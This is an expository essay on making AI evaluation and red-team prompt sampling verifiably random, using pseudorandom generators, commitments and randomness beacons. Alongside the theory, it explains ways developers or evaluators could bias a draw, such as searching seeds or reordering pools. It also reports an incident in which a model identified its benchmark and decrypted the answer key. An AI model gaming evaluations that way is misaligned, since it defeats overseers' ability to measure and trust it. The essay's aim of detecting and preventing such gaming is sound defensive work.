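# Cryptographic pseudorandomness as a source of verifiable randomness for held-out AI evaluations and red-team sampling

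## What has to be random, and who must be unable to predict it

Developers and auditors learn what an AI model can do, and how it misbehaves, by running it on a sample of questions or prompts, often chosen at random. A developer reserves a random part of a dataset for testing, a safety tester sends the model a random selection of hostile prompts, or the owner of a secret test lets outsiders read a few random items from it. Whoever draws the sample usually does so in private, with a few lines of code, and everyone else has to trust that the code ran only once and that nobody picked the result by hand. Cryptographers address this problem with verifiable randomness, a draw that nobody can predict or steer and that anyone can recompute afterwards. How well it works for AI testing depends on what the draw decides and who would benefit from knowing the result early.

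### Held-out items and leaked tests

Language models are now trained on a large part of the public web, together with material that the developer buys, commissions or generates. A good score on questions from the training data is weak evidence of ability, because the model may have memorised the answers. Developers have therefore long evaluated machine learning models on a held-out split, which is data they keep out of training and use only for testing. They normally choose this split at random. If they held out only short questions, the score would measure only how well the model answers short questions. A random split makes the two parts of the data alike except for chance differences, so the held-out score estimates how the model would do on more material of the same kind.

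In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls that statisticians told researchers to lock test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. Hardt thinks this worked surprisingly well for years. It works less well now that models train on huge crawls of the web, because the evaluator neither knows nor controls what is in the training data.

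Benchmark contamination occurs when items from a benchmark (a standard test with a scoring rule), or paraphrases or translations of them, end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files; blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems; question sets for later rounds of training imitate them; and some developers deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard.

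*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the newest measurements of leakage, and they are bad. Researchers gave four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) some solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer, neither of which was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and for 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.17, but fell to 68.55, the lowest, when the researchers marked the leaked items wrong. The lower score probably understates the model's ability, since it could have solved some of those items unaided, but two of the other models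 lost only about a point and a half under the same rule.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) compares contamination to showing students the exam beforehand. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Pass rates on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, and OpenAI has since examined that benchmark too.

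One response is to keep the test private. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a private safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful answers, cover twelve categories, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. MLCommons took two sets from a larger pool of these prompts by "random drawing": 12,000 practice prompts for developers, and 12,000 official prompts that decide the grade and stay confidential. (MLCommons now lists over 24,000 prompts per language.) Because the two sets differ only by chance, the practice score is a fair estimate of the official one, and a model that does much better on the practice set has probably learned those particular prompts rather than the general behaviour. But this reasoning holds only if the drawing was random, and outsiders can't check the official set for signs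 of selection because it is secret.

### A pool of 1,000 prompts

In a smaller example, an evaluator holds a private pool of 1,000 red-team prompts and draws 100 of them. The draw may be for inspection, where outsiders read the prompts to judge whether the pool is any good, or for testing, where the evaluator runs a model on them and reports how often it gave a harmful answer.

Secret tests need inspection. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is almost entirely private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. At that rate, ten problems drawn at random would have included a faulty one more than 99 times in 100, though someone would still have had to notice the fault, which is not guaranteed in research mathematics.

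Rarer flaws are easier to miss. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the general formula. If *k* of the *n* prompts in the pool are bad and the draw takes *m*, the chance that it includes at least one bad prompt is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. For 1,000 prompts and a draw of 100, that comes to 10% if a single prompt is bad, 65% if ten are, and 99.6% if fifty are. All these figures assume that nobody tampered with the draw.

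### Who would gain from steering the draw

A developer who knew which 100 prompts a tester was about to use could train the model on them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of the same kind of prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Knowing the exact prompts would presumably help more.

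Developers can also gain an advantage without predicting anything, by trying many times and keeping the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before it released Llama 4, under an unstated policy that let some companies publish their best result and withdraw the rest. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of 27 variants looks better than it is, and so does the best score from 27 random samples.

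In an inspection, the evaluator is the person to worry about. If the holder of the data draws the sample, "nobody else saw the coin", as Karamuk and colleagues put it. A holder with 50 bad prompts out of 1,000 would much prefer the sample of 100 to come from the other 950. Evaluators have commercial interests too. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point to private organisations that run benchmarks while selling access or consulting, and might bias a test in favour of paying clients.

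Sometimes the developer and the evaluator are hard to separate. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. In the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the rest. This isn't evidence that OpenAI did train on them, but an outsider has no way to find out.

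The model being evaluated also belongs on the list of interested parties, although it has no money at stake, because a capable model with web access could learn about a draw ahead of time. In March 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reported that Anthropic's model had worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. Anthropic lowered one result on that benchmark slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%, after flagging 11 "unintended solutions". When it reran those problems without the leaks, 8 of the 11 answers were still right.

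The remaining group is the people who read the result. Ghosh and colleagues designed their grades for readers who must decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use, and *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) argues that independent researchers must verify the scores that frontier companies report. Letting one of these outsiders make the draw would not solve the problem, because everyone else would have to trust that outsider, who may be careless or a competitor.

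Who must be unable to predict the draw depends on its purpose. The developer and the model must be unable to predict which prompts will be drawn for testing. When prompts are drawn for inspection, the evaluator must be unable to predict the selection, even though they know every prompt in the pool.

### Three properties, and a script that has none of them

To satisfy all these people, a draw needs three properties. Nobody can predict beforehand which 100 prompts it will select. Nobody can bias the result, either by influencing the draw or by repeating it until they get a result they like. Anyone can check afterwards that the agreed procedure selects those 100 prompts from the pool as it stood before the draw.

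A source of randomness can have some of these properties without the others. An evaluator who rolls dice in private cannot predict any single roll, but can keep rolling until the result suits them, and nobody can check. Anyone can look up last week's lottery numbers and nobody can alter them, but because the numbers are already known, a holder could arrange the pool to get the sample they want.

Most people pick the items with a short script. The script calls a generator, an algorithm that turns a short starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Programmers often write the seed into the code, and 42 is a common choice. The same list, software and seed will produce the same sample on any machine, so two laboratories can compare results on identical items. This reproducibility is enough for colleagues who trust each other.

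A fixed seed gives no protection against someone with a motive to cheat. The draw is predictable because anyone who has the script can run it today and see what it will select. With little more effort, whoever holds the list can also bias the draw. Given a list of 1,000 prompts, seed 42 picks the same 100 positions every time, so the holder can put 100 good prompts in those positions and fill the other 900 with bad ones. An outsider who later runs the script will get exactly the published sample, which confirms that the script is deterministic but doesn't show when the holder put the list in order or whether it is still the same list.

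A holder who is free to choose the seed need not touch the list at all. By the formula above, a random draw misses ten bad prompts about 35% of the time, so about three seeds are enough, on average, to find a clean sample. Fifty bad prompts take about 220 seeds. Even with a hundred bad prompts, a tenth of the pool, the search takes roughly 70,000 seeds, which a laptop can try in under a minute. The holder then publishes the lucky seed as if it were arbitrary. (A conventional number like 42 does at least rule out this trick, though not the reordering.)

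A better generator would not fix this. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, was designed to pass statistical tests, not to resist prediction. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator does resist prediction, but only by people who do not know the seed, and here the seed is in the script. Truong and colleagues make a related point about economic models in which randomness in a test discourages gaming. They note that the test set is no longer random to a developer who knows it.

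### Fixing the pool before the seed exists

The script does not specify the order of events. The pool has to be final before anyone knows the seed, and the seed has to come from a source that none of the parties controls.

The evaluator fixes the pool of prompts using a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files that share one. The evaluator mixes a secret random string, called a salt, into each prompt before hashing it, then publishes the fingerprint. The salt prevents anyone from guessing the wording and confirming the guess. The published fingerprint is called a commitment because it keeps the prompt secret but lets others detect any substitution once the prompt is revealed. The seed comes from a randomness beacon, a public service that releases fresh random values on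 a schedule. Nobody can know these values beforehand, and anyone can check them afterwards.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposed this combination for AI tests, using public randomness to choose which private questions a holder must reveal. Karamuk and colleagues turned it into a working protocol. A few seconds after the commitment, the beacon emits a value that selects which prompts the evaluator must open, and a missing prompt counts as a failure.

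If all of it works, chance selected the 100 prompts and the draw was fair, given some assumptions about mathematics and about the people who run the beacon. Cryptography has much less to offer on whether a fair draw shows what people want to know about the model. Karamuk and colleagues limit their guarantee to the committed set, so an evaluator who quietly dropped the awkward prompts before committing would pass every check. Fair sampling also doesn't help if the model has already seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval before the leaked problems were removed, so any 100 problems drawn from the original set would have given it full marks, whatever the seed.

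## What a pseudorandom generator guarantees

A randomness beacon releases a short value, typically a few hundred bits, but a draw can need far more. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 prompts from 1,000, so making every sample equally likely takes at least 464 random bits. Splitting 24,000 prompts, about the scale of the MLCommons benchmark, into a practice half and an official half takes nearly 24,000 bits. A pseudorandom generator stretches the short value, called the seed, to whatever length the draw needs. The seed fixes every bit of the longer string, so the string is not truly random, but it can be as good as random to someone who does not know the seed.

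### The definition

Formally, a generator is a deterministic function *G* that turns a seed *x* of *n* bits into a string *G*(*x*) of *m* bits, where *m* is larger than *n*. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a survey of the theory, calls the difference *m* − *n* the stretch. Now take any procedure *T* that reads an *m*-bit string and answers 1 for "random" or 0 for "not random". Give it either *G*(*x*), for a seed chosen by fair coin flips, or *u*, a string made entirely of coin flips. The advantage of *T* is

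Adv(*T*) = | Pr[*T*(*G*(*x*)) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*u*) = 1] |.

A procedure that always gives the same answer has an advantage of 0, and one that never makes a mistake has an advantage of 1. The generator is pseudorandom if no efficient procedure has more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers call a procedure with a non-negligible advantage a distinguisher.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, quantifies "efficient" and "negligible" by calling two sources of strings (*s*, *ε*)-indistinguishable if no circuit with at most *s* logic gates can tell them apart with an advantage above *ε*. This definition suits AI testing because the developer's computing power is enormous but finite.

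*Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains the definition by comparing the share of all strings of, say, ten billion bits that pass some fast test with the share of seeds whose outputs pass it. For a pseudorandom generator, the two shares are very close for every such test. For example, the compression program gzip can almost never shorten a random string, so it can almost never shorten the generator's output either, even though the seed is a tiny description of that output.

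### How many samples a seed can reach

A seed of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different samples, however long the generator's output. With a 32-bit seed, at most 4.3 billion of the 2⁴⁶⁴ possible samples can occur, and a program that tries 100,000 seeds a second can test them all in about 12 hours. Someone who learned the first four prompts in the order the script drew them could search for a seed that produces them. There are about a trillion ways to draw four prompts in order, over 200 times the number of seeds, so usually only one seed fits. Running the script with that seed would reveal the other 96 prompts. Any generator with a seed this short is vulnerable to this search, however well it is designed.

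A 256-bit seed has far too many possible values to search, but a generator using one can still produce at most one in 2²⁰⁸ of the possible samples.

No generator's output is statistically close to random. *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* gives a test that distinguishes any generator from coin flips by checking whether a string is one of the generator's possible outputs. The answer is always yes for the generator and almost never yes for coin flips. But running the test takes something like an exhaustive search for the seed, as Levin points out in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*. For a 100-bit seed that produces 100 million bits, Brands and Gill (1995) calculated in *Cryptography, Statistics and Pseudorandomness. I* that a million supercomputers, each generating a million sequences a second, would need about forty billion years. The definition of "as good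 as random" therefore counts only tests that somebody could actually run.

The missing samples do no harm because nobody can find a property that the reachable samples have and the others lack. Suppose a pool has ten bad prompts, and about 35% of all possible samples contain none of them. If 40% of the seeds gave such a sample, checking for those ten prompts would be a fast test with an advantage of about 0.05. A secure generator rules out such a test, so the share among seeds must also be 35%, give or take a negligible error. The same goes for the average length of the prompts in the sample, their difficulty for a given model, or anything else that someone without the seed could compute.

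### From coin tosses to one-way functions

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, use a coin toss to conclude that randomness is relative to the observer's computing resources. A gambler who bets while the coin is spinning in the air wins only half the time, even though the throw has already settled the outcome. A pocket calculator doesn't help, but a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed might raise the success rate to 51%.

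Their generator has to pass what they call the next-bit test, which means that no feasible computation, given the bits so far but not the seed, can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. To build one, they use a function *f* that permutes a set of numbers, and a yes-or-no question *B* about those numbers. *B* has to be hard to answer from a number *y* alone, but easy for anyone who knows which number *f* maps to *y*. They get such a pair from the discrete logarithm problem. Raising a fixed number to the power *x*, modulo a large prime, is easy, but recovering *x* from the result seems to be very hard. *B* is the question of whether *x* has one carefully chosen property.

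The generator starts from a random number, applies *f* repeatedly, computes the bit *B* at each step, and outputs the bits in reverse order. The proof depends on this reversal. Suppose someone has a good predictor for the next bit and wants to know *B*(*y*) for some *y*. They compute *f*(*y*), *f*(*f*(*y*)) and so on, and *B* is easy to compute for each of these values because they know the input to *f* that produced it. In reverse order, those bits look like the beginning of the generator's output, and the next bit is *B*(*y*). The predictor would therefore let them find *B*(*y*), which is hard to compute from *y* alone, and with some more work solve the discrete logarithm problem.

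Andrew Yao proved that any generator that passes the next-bit test passes every efficient statistical test. His proof uses a technique now called the hybrid argument. It involves *m* + 1 kinds of string, where kind *i* begins with *i* bits from the generator and continues with coin flips. Kind 0 is therefore all coin flips, and kind *m* is all generator output. If a test distinguishes kind 0 from kind *m* with advantage *ε*, it must distinguish some pair of neighbouring kinds with advantage at least *ε*/*m*, because *m* smaller differences could not add up to *ε*.

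Neighbours differ only in whether one bit comes from the generator or a coin flip, so a test that distinguishes them can be used to predict that bit. The predictor gives the test the known bits, a guess for the next one and coin flips for the rest. It keeps the guess if the test responds as it does to generator output, and otherwise reverses it. For a 1,000-bit string and a test with an advantage of 10%, this predictor is right at least 50.01% of the time. A generator that passes the next-bit test rules out even this small an advantage over guessing.

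Yao's construction worked for any one-way permutation. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) removed the need for a permutation. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard, on average, to invert; multiplying two large random primes is the standard candidate. The paper's construction uses such a function to produce output that looks more random than it is to an observer with limited computing power. It then takes many independent copies and uses hash functions to concentrate the apparent randomness into a string that looks completely random to that observer. Conversely, any pseudorandom generator is itself a one-way function, because anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random strings.

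The general construction proves that generators are possible, but it is impractical. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* gives its seed length as on the order of *n*⁸ bits for a one-way function on *n* bits. For *n* = 128 that is about nine petabytes, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the few hundred coin flips it would replace. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan's *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* later gave a simpler and more efficient construction. In practice, programmers use fast ciphers such as AES or ChaCha20 and assume directly that their output is pseudorandom, based on the record of attempts to break them.

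Even a "provably secure" generator has been proven secure only on the assumption that a stated problem is hard. *A simple unpredictable pseudo random number generator* (1986) describes a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo *N*, the product of two secret primes. Its security theorem assumes that quadratic residuosity, the problem of deciding whether a number is a square modulo *N* without knowing the primes, is hard. If someone finds a fast way to solve that problem, the theorem will still be true but will no longer show that the generator is secure. Håstad and colleagues note that one-way functions do not exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An unconditional proof that some generator is secure would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

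### Pseudorandom functions

A generator produces one long string, which is awkward for an auditor who wants to check a single prompt out of millions. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to jump straight to any position in an astronomically long string. They take a generator that doubles the length of its seed and split the output into a left half and a right half. Each half becomes a new seed, and repeating this for *k* rounds gives a tree with 2ᵏ leaves, too many to write down. But anyone with the original seed can reach the leaf for a given *k*-bit input in *k* steps, going left for each 0 and right for each 1. The string at that leaf is the function's value for that input.

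The result is a pseudorandom function. A tester without the seed can ask for the function's values at any inputs and still cannot tell them from coin flips. The proof is another hybrid argument, which replaces the tree with fresh random strings one level at a time. An evaluator could use such a function to give each prompt a random-looking number, and anyone who later learns the seed could check one prompt's number without recomputing the others.

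Goldreich and colleagues also suggest designing a protocol by first proving it secure with truly random functions, then running it with pseudorandom ones. The protocol stays secure because an adversary who could break only the pseudorandom version would be a distinguisher.

### From a test score to a distinguisher

The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluation. Suppose that a model tends to score better on prompts that a generator picked than on prompts that coin flips picked. Then the following procedure, which receives a string from an unknown source, can tell the two sources apart:

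1. Train the model exactly as the developer did.
2. Use the string to draw 100 prompts from the pool.
3. Run the model on those prompts and compute the score.
4. Answer 1 if the score is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model scores above 80% with probability 0.05 on a truly random sample and 0.15 on a pseudorandom one. With its threshold at 80%, the procedure then has an advantage of 0.10, which a sound generator rules out. If no procedure of this size has an advantage above *ε*, the chance of passing any given threshold differs by at most *ε* between truly random and pseudorandom samples. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, also differs by at most *ε*, because it is the integral of those chances over all thresholds.

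Brands and Gill make the same point about statistical simulations. A researcher may use 60 million simulated coin tosses to draw one graph but looks only at a few numbers computed from them. Computing those numbers is a feasible test of the generator.

The argument does not depend on how the model works or what it has learned. A developer who knew that the evaluator would use AES could train a model on billions of AES outputs, hoping it would learn a pattern. That training run is part of the procedure, so the guarantee covers it. The guarantee also covers inspections. If the evaluator fixes the pool before the seed exists, they would find bad prompts as often with a pseudorandom draw as with a random one.

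All these statements are about probabilities over the choice of seed, so they do not show that a particular sample of 100 prompts is typical. A truly random draw can also be atypical.

The argument can fail at the training step. The procedure receives a string but not the seed, so it can repeat the developer's training only if that training didn't depend on the seed. A developer who knew the seed could train on the prompts it selects. The procedure would need the seed to repeat that training, and then it would no longer be a distinguisher as defined, so the model could score 100% on the sample without revealing any weakness in the generator. The argument would fail in the same way if someone passed the drawn prompts to the developer before training ended, even if the seed stayed secret.

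### Counting the training run

The theorems usually define "efficient" as polynomial time, which describes how the work grows with seed length, but an evaluator needs a figure for a particular seed length. The procedure above includes a full training run, which takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 2⁸⁶, for the largest models. The circuit definition counts logic gates, and one multiplication takes roughly a thousand, so the total is closer to 2⁹⁶ gates. Running the trained model on 100 prompts adds very little.

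If the developer had finished the model before the seed existed, an evaluator could leave out the training and treat the finished weights as given. Including the training is more cautious because it allows for a developer who devotes the whole run to attacking the generator.

The most basic attack is to try seeds one by one. Suppose each try takes a single operation, which is far less than a real attacker would need. Then 2⁸⁶ operations, one training run's worth, would cover one in 2⁴² of the possible 128-bit seeds, or about one in four trillion, and one in 2¹⁷⁰ of the 256-bit seeds. A 64-bit seed is too short, since the same number of operations would allow about four million for every seed. The 100-bit seed that looked safe in 1995 is no longer comfortably safe either, because those operations could cover one seed in 16,000.

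A 128-bit seed is long enough to withstand a brute-force search by anyone with a frontier developer's resources. A 256-bit seed takes the evaluator no extra effort and adds a safety margin against larger computers and attacks that are faster than brute force. Neither length helps if a structural flaw in the generator lets an attacker avoid the search.

### Transformers that predict ordinary generators

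Most of the generators in everyday software do have such flaws. Their designers wanted speed and good results on a fixed list of statistical tests. The classic example is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the last number by a constant *a*, adds a constant *c* and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus *m*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* *x*ₜ + *c*) mod *m*.

Blum and Micali cite an algorithm by Joan Plumstead that can infer the whole sequence even when *a*, *c* and *m* are all unknown. Weak generators can also cause problems when nobody is cheating. Brands and Gill retell a story in which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Betty Scott tried t-tests on thousands of generated samples and found that the results varied periodically along the sequence.

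Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) showed in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can learn to predict such generators from examples. They trained small models on about a million linear congruential sequences of 512 numbers each, then tested them on sequences with values of *a* and *c* that were not in the training data. For a modulus of 2³², one of their five models reached 100% accuracy and stayed there. In a harder test where the modulus was also new to the model, the method worked for moduli up to about 2¹⁶.

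The researchers also found how the models did it. When the modulus is a power of two, the lowest binary digit of the numbers repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. The model looks back a suitable power-of-two number of steps, copies the digits that repeat over that interval, and computes the rest. Its accuracy jumps each time the sequence gets long enough for one more digit to repeat.

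PCG generators, which include the default in the numerical library NumPy, hide these patterns by shifting, rotating and mixing the digits of the internal state and outputting only part of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, found that this makes prediction harder but not impossible. These are the main results for both families:

| Generator | Size of internal state | Numbers the model saw first | Accuracy on the next number |
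|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential | 32 bits | under 512 | 100% (one model of five) |
| PCG | 16 bits | 128 | nearly 100% |
| PCG | 18 bits | 512 | 99.1% |
| PCG | 20 bits | 640 | 97.0% |
| PCG | 22 bits | 1,279 | 92.6% |

In the last row, random guessing would be right once in 2,048 tries. The model for that row had about 52 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its final stage of training took about 12 hours on two GPUs. A model trained from scratch on a 20-bit generator got stuck at 4% accuracy. The researchers got past this by starting from a model that had already learned an 18-bit generator.

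A predictor like this is a distinguisher in Yao's sense, and the models learned the patterns without a human pointing them out. But the generators in these experiments are very small. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state, with 2¹⁰⁶ times as many possible values as the largest PCG tested. Tao and Barkeshli found that the number of outputs a model needs before it predicts well is about half the square root of the number of possible states. If that rule held for NumPy's generator, the model would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine quintillion. The rule was fitted to states of 14 to 22 bits, so it is weak evidence about a 128-bit state, but it suggests that this method won't predict NumPy's generator.

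Older methods have already broken the full-size generator. Tao and Barkeshli describe a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers its internal state from 64 outputs if the attacker knows its constants. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time, which a thousand cores could supply in a day. A draw from 1,000 prompts reveals only about ten bits of each output, so the attack would not carry over directly, but an evaluator shouldn't have to rely on that. Cryptographic generators are designed to resist every kind of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Tao and Barkeshli leave the question of whether transformers can make any progress against them to future work.

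### Secret for the draw, public for the check

Blum and Micali stress that the strength of their generator depends only on the secrecy of the seed, so anyone may study the program. But an outsider who wants to check the sample has to run the generator again with the same seed, and anyone who has the seed can recognise the generator's output. The seed must therefore stay unknown until the developer has finished the model and the evaluator has fixed the pool, and then it must become public.

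Advantage is defined for a seed chosen by fair coin flips. If an evaluator tries many seeds and keeps one that gives a favorable result, the generator's guarantee no longer applies, however strong the generator is. Publishing the seed does not prove that it was chosen at random, so the checker also has to know where it came from.

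## Where the seed comes from and how others can check it

The simplest way to keep the seed secret until the draw is to use one that is created only after the developer has finished the model and the evaluator has committed to the pool, the sampling program and the rule for obtaining the seed. The seed can then be made public as soon as it exists. In *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) call it an essential principle that users specify every detail of how they will use a random value before the value appears.

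There are several ways to produce a seed that nobody could know or influence beforehand, and they require trust in different people.

### Two parties and a coin toss

A developer and an evaluator who distrust each other can make the seed together. In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum's *Coin flipping* showed how two people can toss a coin without meeting. The guesser picks two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends their product *n*. The tosser picks a random number *x* and sends the remainder of *x*² after division by *n*. The result of the toss is the Jacobi symbol of *x*, which is +1 or −1 and easy to compute from *x* and *n*. Numbers with either symbol could have produced the same remainder, so the guesser has to guess the symbol. The tosser then reveals *x*, and can't switch to a number with the other symbol, because finding one that gives the same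 remainder would be as hard as factoring *n*.

The remainder in Blum's protocol is a commitment. With a hash function, the same idea produces a whole seed. Each party picks a random 256-bit string and publishes its salted hash. Once both hashes are out, the parties reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree. If either party chose at random, the result is random, whatever the other did. (The parties should include their names in the hashes. Otherwise one of them could copy the other's hash, then copy the other's string, and the seed would be all zeros.)

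Whoever reveals second sees the other string first, so they know the seed before anyone else. If they dislike it, they can claim their computer crashed and ask to start again. With ten bad prompts in the pool of 1,000, one restart raises an evaluator's chance of drawing a sample with none of them from 35% to 57%. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, calls this the last-revealer attack and describes every multi-party protocol for generating public randomness as essentially a patch for it.

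One fix is to penalize quitting, for example by failing any evaluator who doesn't reveal during an inspection. But this also punishes honest evaluators whose systems crash, and it deters cheats only if the penalty exceeds what they stand to gain. The Ethereum blockchain withholds a reward from participants who don't reveal, but Bonneau cites a 2024 analysis in which Kaya Alpturer and Matthew Weinberg found that not revealing can still be profitable.

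A larger group can do better by having each member split their string into shares and send them to the others. An honest majority can then reconstruct any string that goes missing. Two parties can't do this, because if one cheats there is no honest majority. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no ordinary protocol can guarantee a fair coin flip when half the participants may cheat.

The way around Cleve's result is a delay function, a computation whose steps must run one after another, so that a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. Suppose the parties have ten minutes to publish their strings, with no commitments, and the function then takes an hour to turn the combined strings into a seed. The last contributor can choose any string but can't find out before the deadline which seed it will produce. A *verifiable* delay function also produces a short proof, so others can check the result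 without repeating the hour-long computation. The Chia blockchain has used one since 2021. Bonneau and three colleagues proved in 2025 that some kind of delay is unavoidable if a majority may be dishonest.

The drawbacks are that people have to wait, someone has to run the computation, and the method relies on fairly new mathematical assumptions. It also fails if someone has unexpectedly fast hardware. Someone whose machines ran ten times faster than assumed would finish the hour's work in six minutes, which leaves time to test many strings in parallel and submit the best one.

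### Beacons run by one institution

The developer and evaluator can avoid all this if an outsider publishes random values. Michael Rabin's *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983) proposed a beacon that emits random integers, so that people could sign contracts or exchange secrets by electronic mail with only a small chance of being cheated by the other party. Without a beacon, such exchanges provably need a trusted intermediary. The beacon's operator requires less trust than an intermediary, because the operator never handles the transaction and needn't know about it.

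NIST has run a prototype randomness beacon since 2013, which it says publishes a "pulse" containing 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each pulse also has a number, a timestamp, a signature and the hash of the previous pulse, so even NIST can't alter an old pulse without breaking the chain that follows it. The project's goals, listed in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, include preventing auditors from biasing a selection or being accused of doing so, and preventing the people they audit from learning the selection in advance.

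The signature proves that a pulse came from NIST, but not that its bits were random. Kelsey and colleagues describe what a corrupt insider could do. The insider could make the beacon's software replace its random input with an encrypted counter, which would look random to everyone except an accomplice with the key. The insider could also have the software prepare many candidate pulses and release the most favorable one. With hardware that makes about a million signatures a minute, the insider could arrange a one-in-a-million outcome, which is more than enough to hide a hundred bad prompts in the pool of 1,000.

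Peralta, in *The NIST Randomness Beacon*, replies that users don't have to trust NIST, because a "cooked" number could target only one application and anyone can mix the beacon with other sources. The first point doesn't help a user whose application is the target. The second is stronger, and Kelsey and colleagues give a procedure for combining beacons. Each pulse contains the hash of a value that the beacon will reveal in its next pulse. The user collects a pulse from each of two beacons, waits for the next pair, and hashes everything together into a seed. A dishonest operator has to fix its beacon's value before seeing the honest beacon's, so the seed is random if at least one beacon is honest. The dishonest operator could still refuse to publish after seeing the other value, so the user has to decide beforehand what to do in that case.

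### A beacon with twenty operators

The drand network, which launched in 2019, divides the job among academic and industrial operators. In March 2025 there were 20 of them, according to Bonneau, and any 11 could produce an output. drand's *Cryptography* explains the steps, which with those numbers are as follows:

1. The operators jointly create a signing key that none of them ever sees. The key is the value at zero of a polynomial of degree 10, and each operator holds the polynomial's value at one other point. Eleven points determine the whole polynomial, while ten reveal nothing about its value at zero.
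2. In each round, every operator uses their share of the key to make a partial signature on the hash of the round number. (In the original version they also include the previous round's signature.)
3. Anyone who collects 11 partial signatures can combine them into a full signature and check it against the network's public key.
4. The hash of the full signature is the random value.

The signature scheme, BLS, allows only one valid signature for each message and key, and any 11 partial signatures combine into it. The operators therefore cannot choose the signature, and one who refuses to sign does not change it as long as 11 others sign. The original network completes a round every 30 seconds, and the network announced in drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) completes one every three seconds.

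Anyone who obtains 11 shares can compute all future values, because the key determines every output. drand's *Security Model* points out that such an attacker still could not change any of them. This protects an inspection less than it seems to, because an evaluator who knew next week's value could arrange the pool around it before committing, just as with seed 42. Nobody would notice, since the outputs would be exactly the ones that honest operators produce. drand recommends that operators regularly replace their shares, which makes old ones useless to a thief who has fewer than 11. The key stays the same, though, so a thief who has 11 can predict the network's outputs until the operators start again with a new key.

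Other failures are less serious. If ten of the 20 operators go offline, the network stops until one returns. An attacker who blocks enough operators could become the eleventh signer the network needs, see the value first and decide when to release it. An evaluator should therefore name a round number rather than a clock time, and commit well before that round.

### A split that stays secret

Once a beacon value is published, anyone can work out which positions in the pool it selects. That is fine for a single inspection, but not for a held-out split of data that the developer can read, because the developer would know which items to train on. The pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues could give each item a secret number, but the data holder couldn't prove one item's number without revealing the seed, and with it all the other items' numbers.

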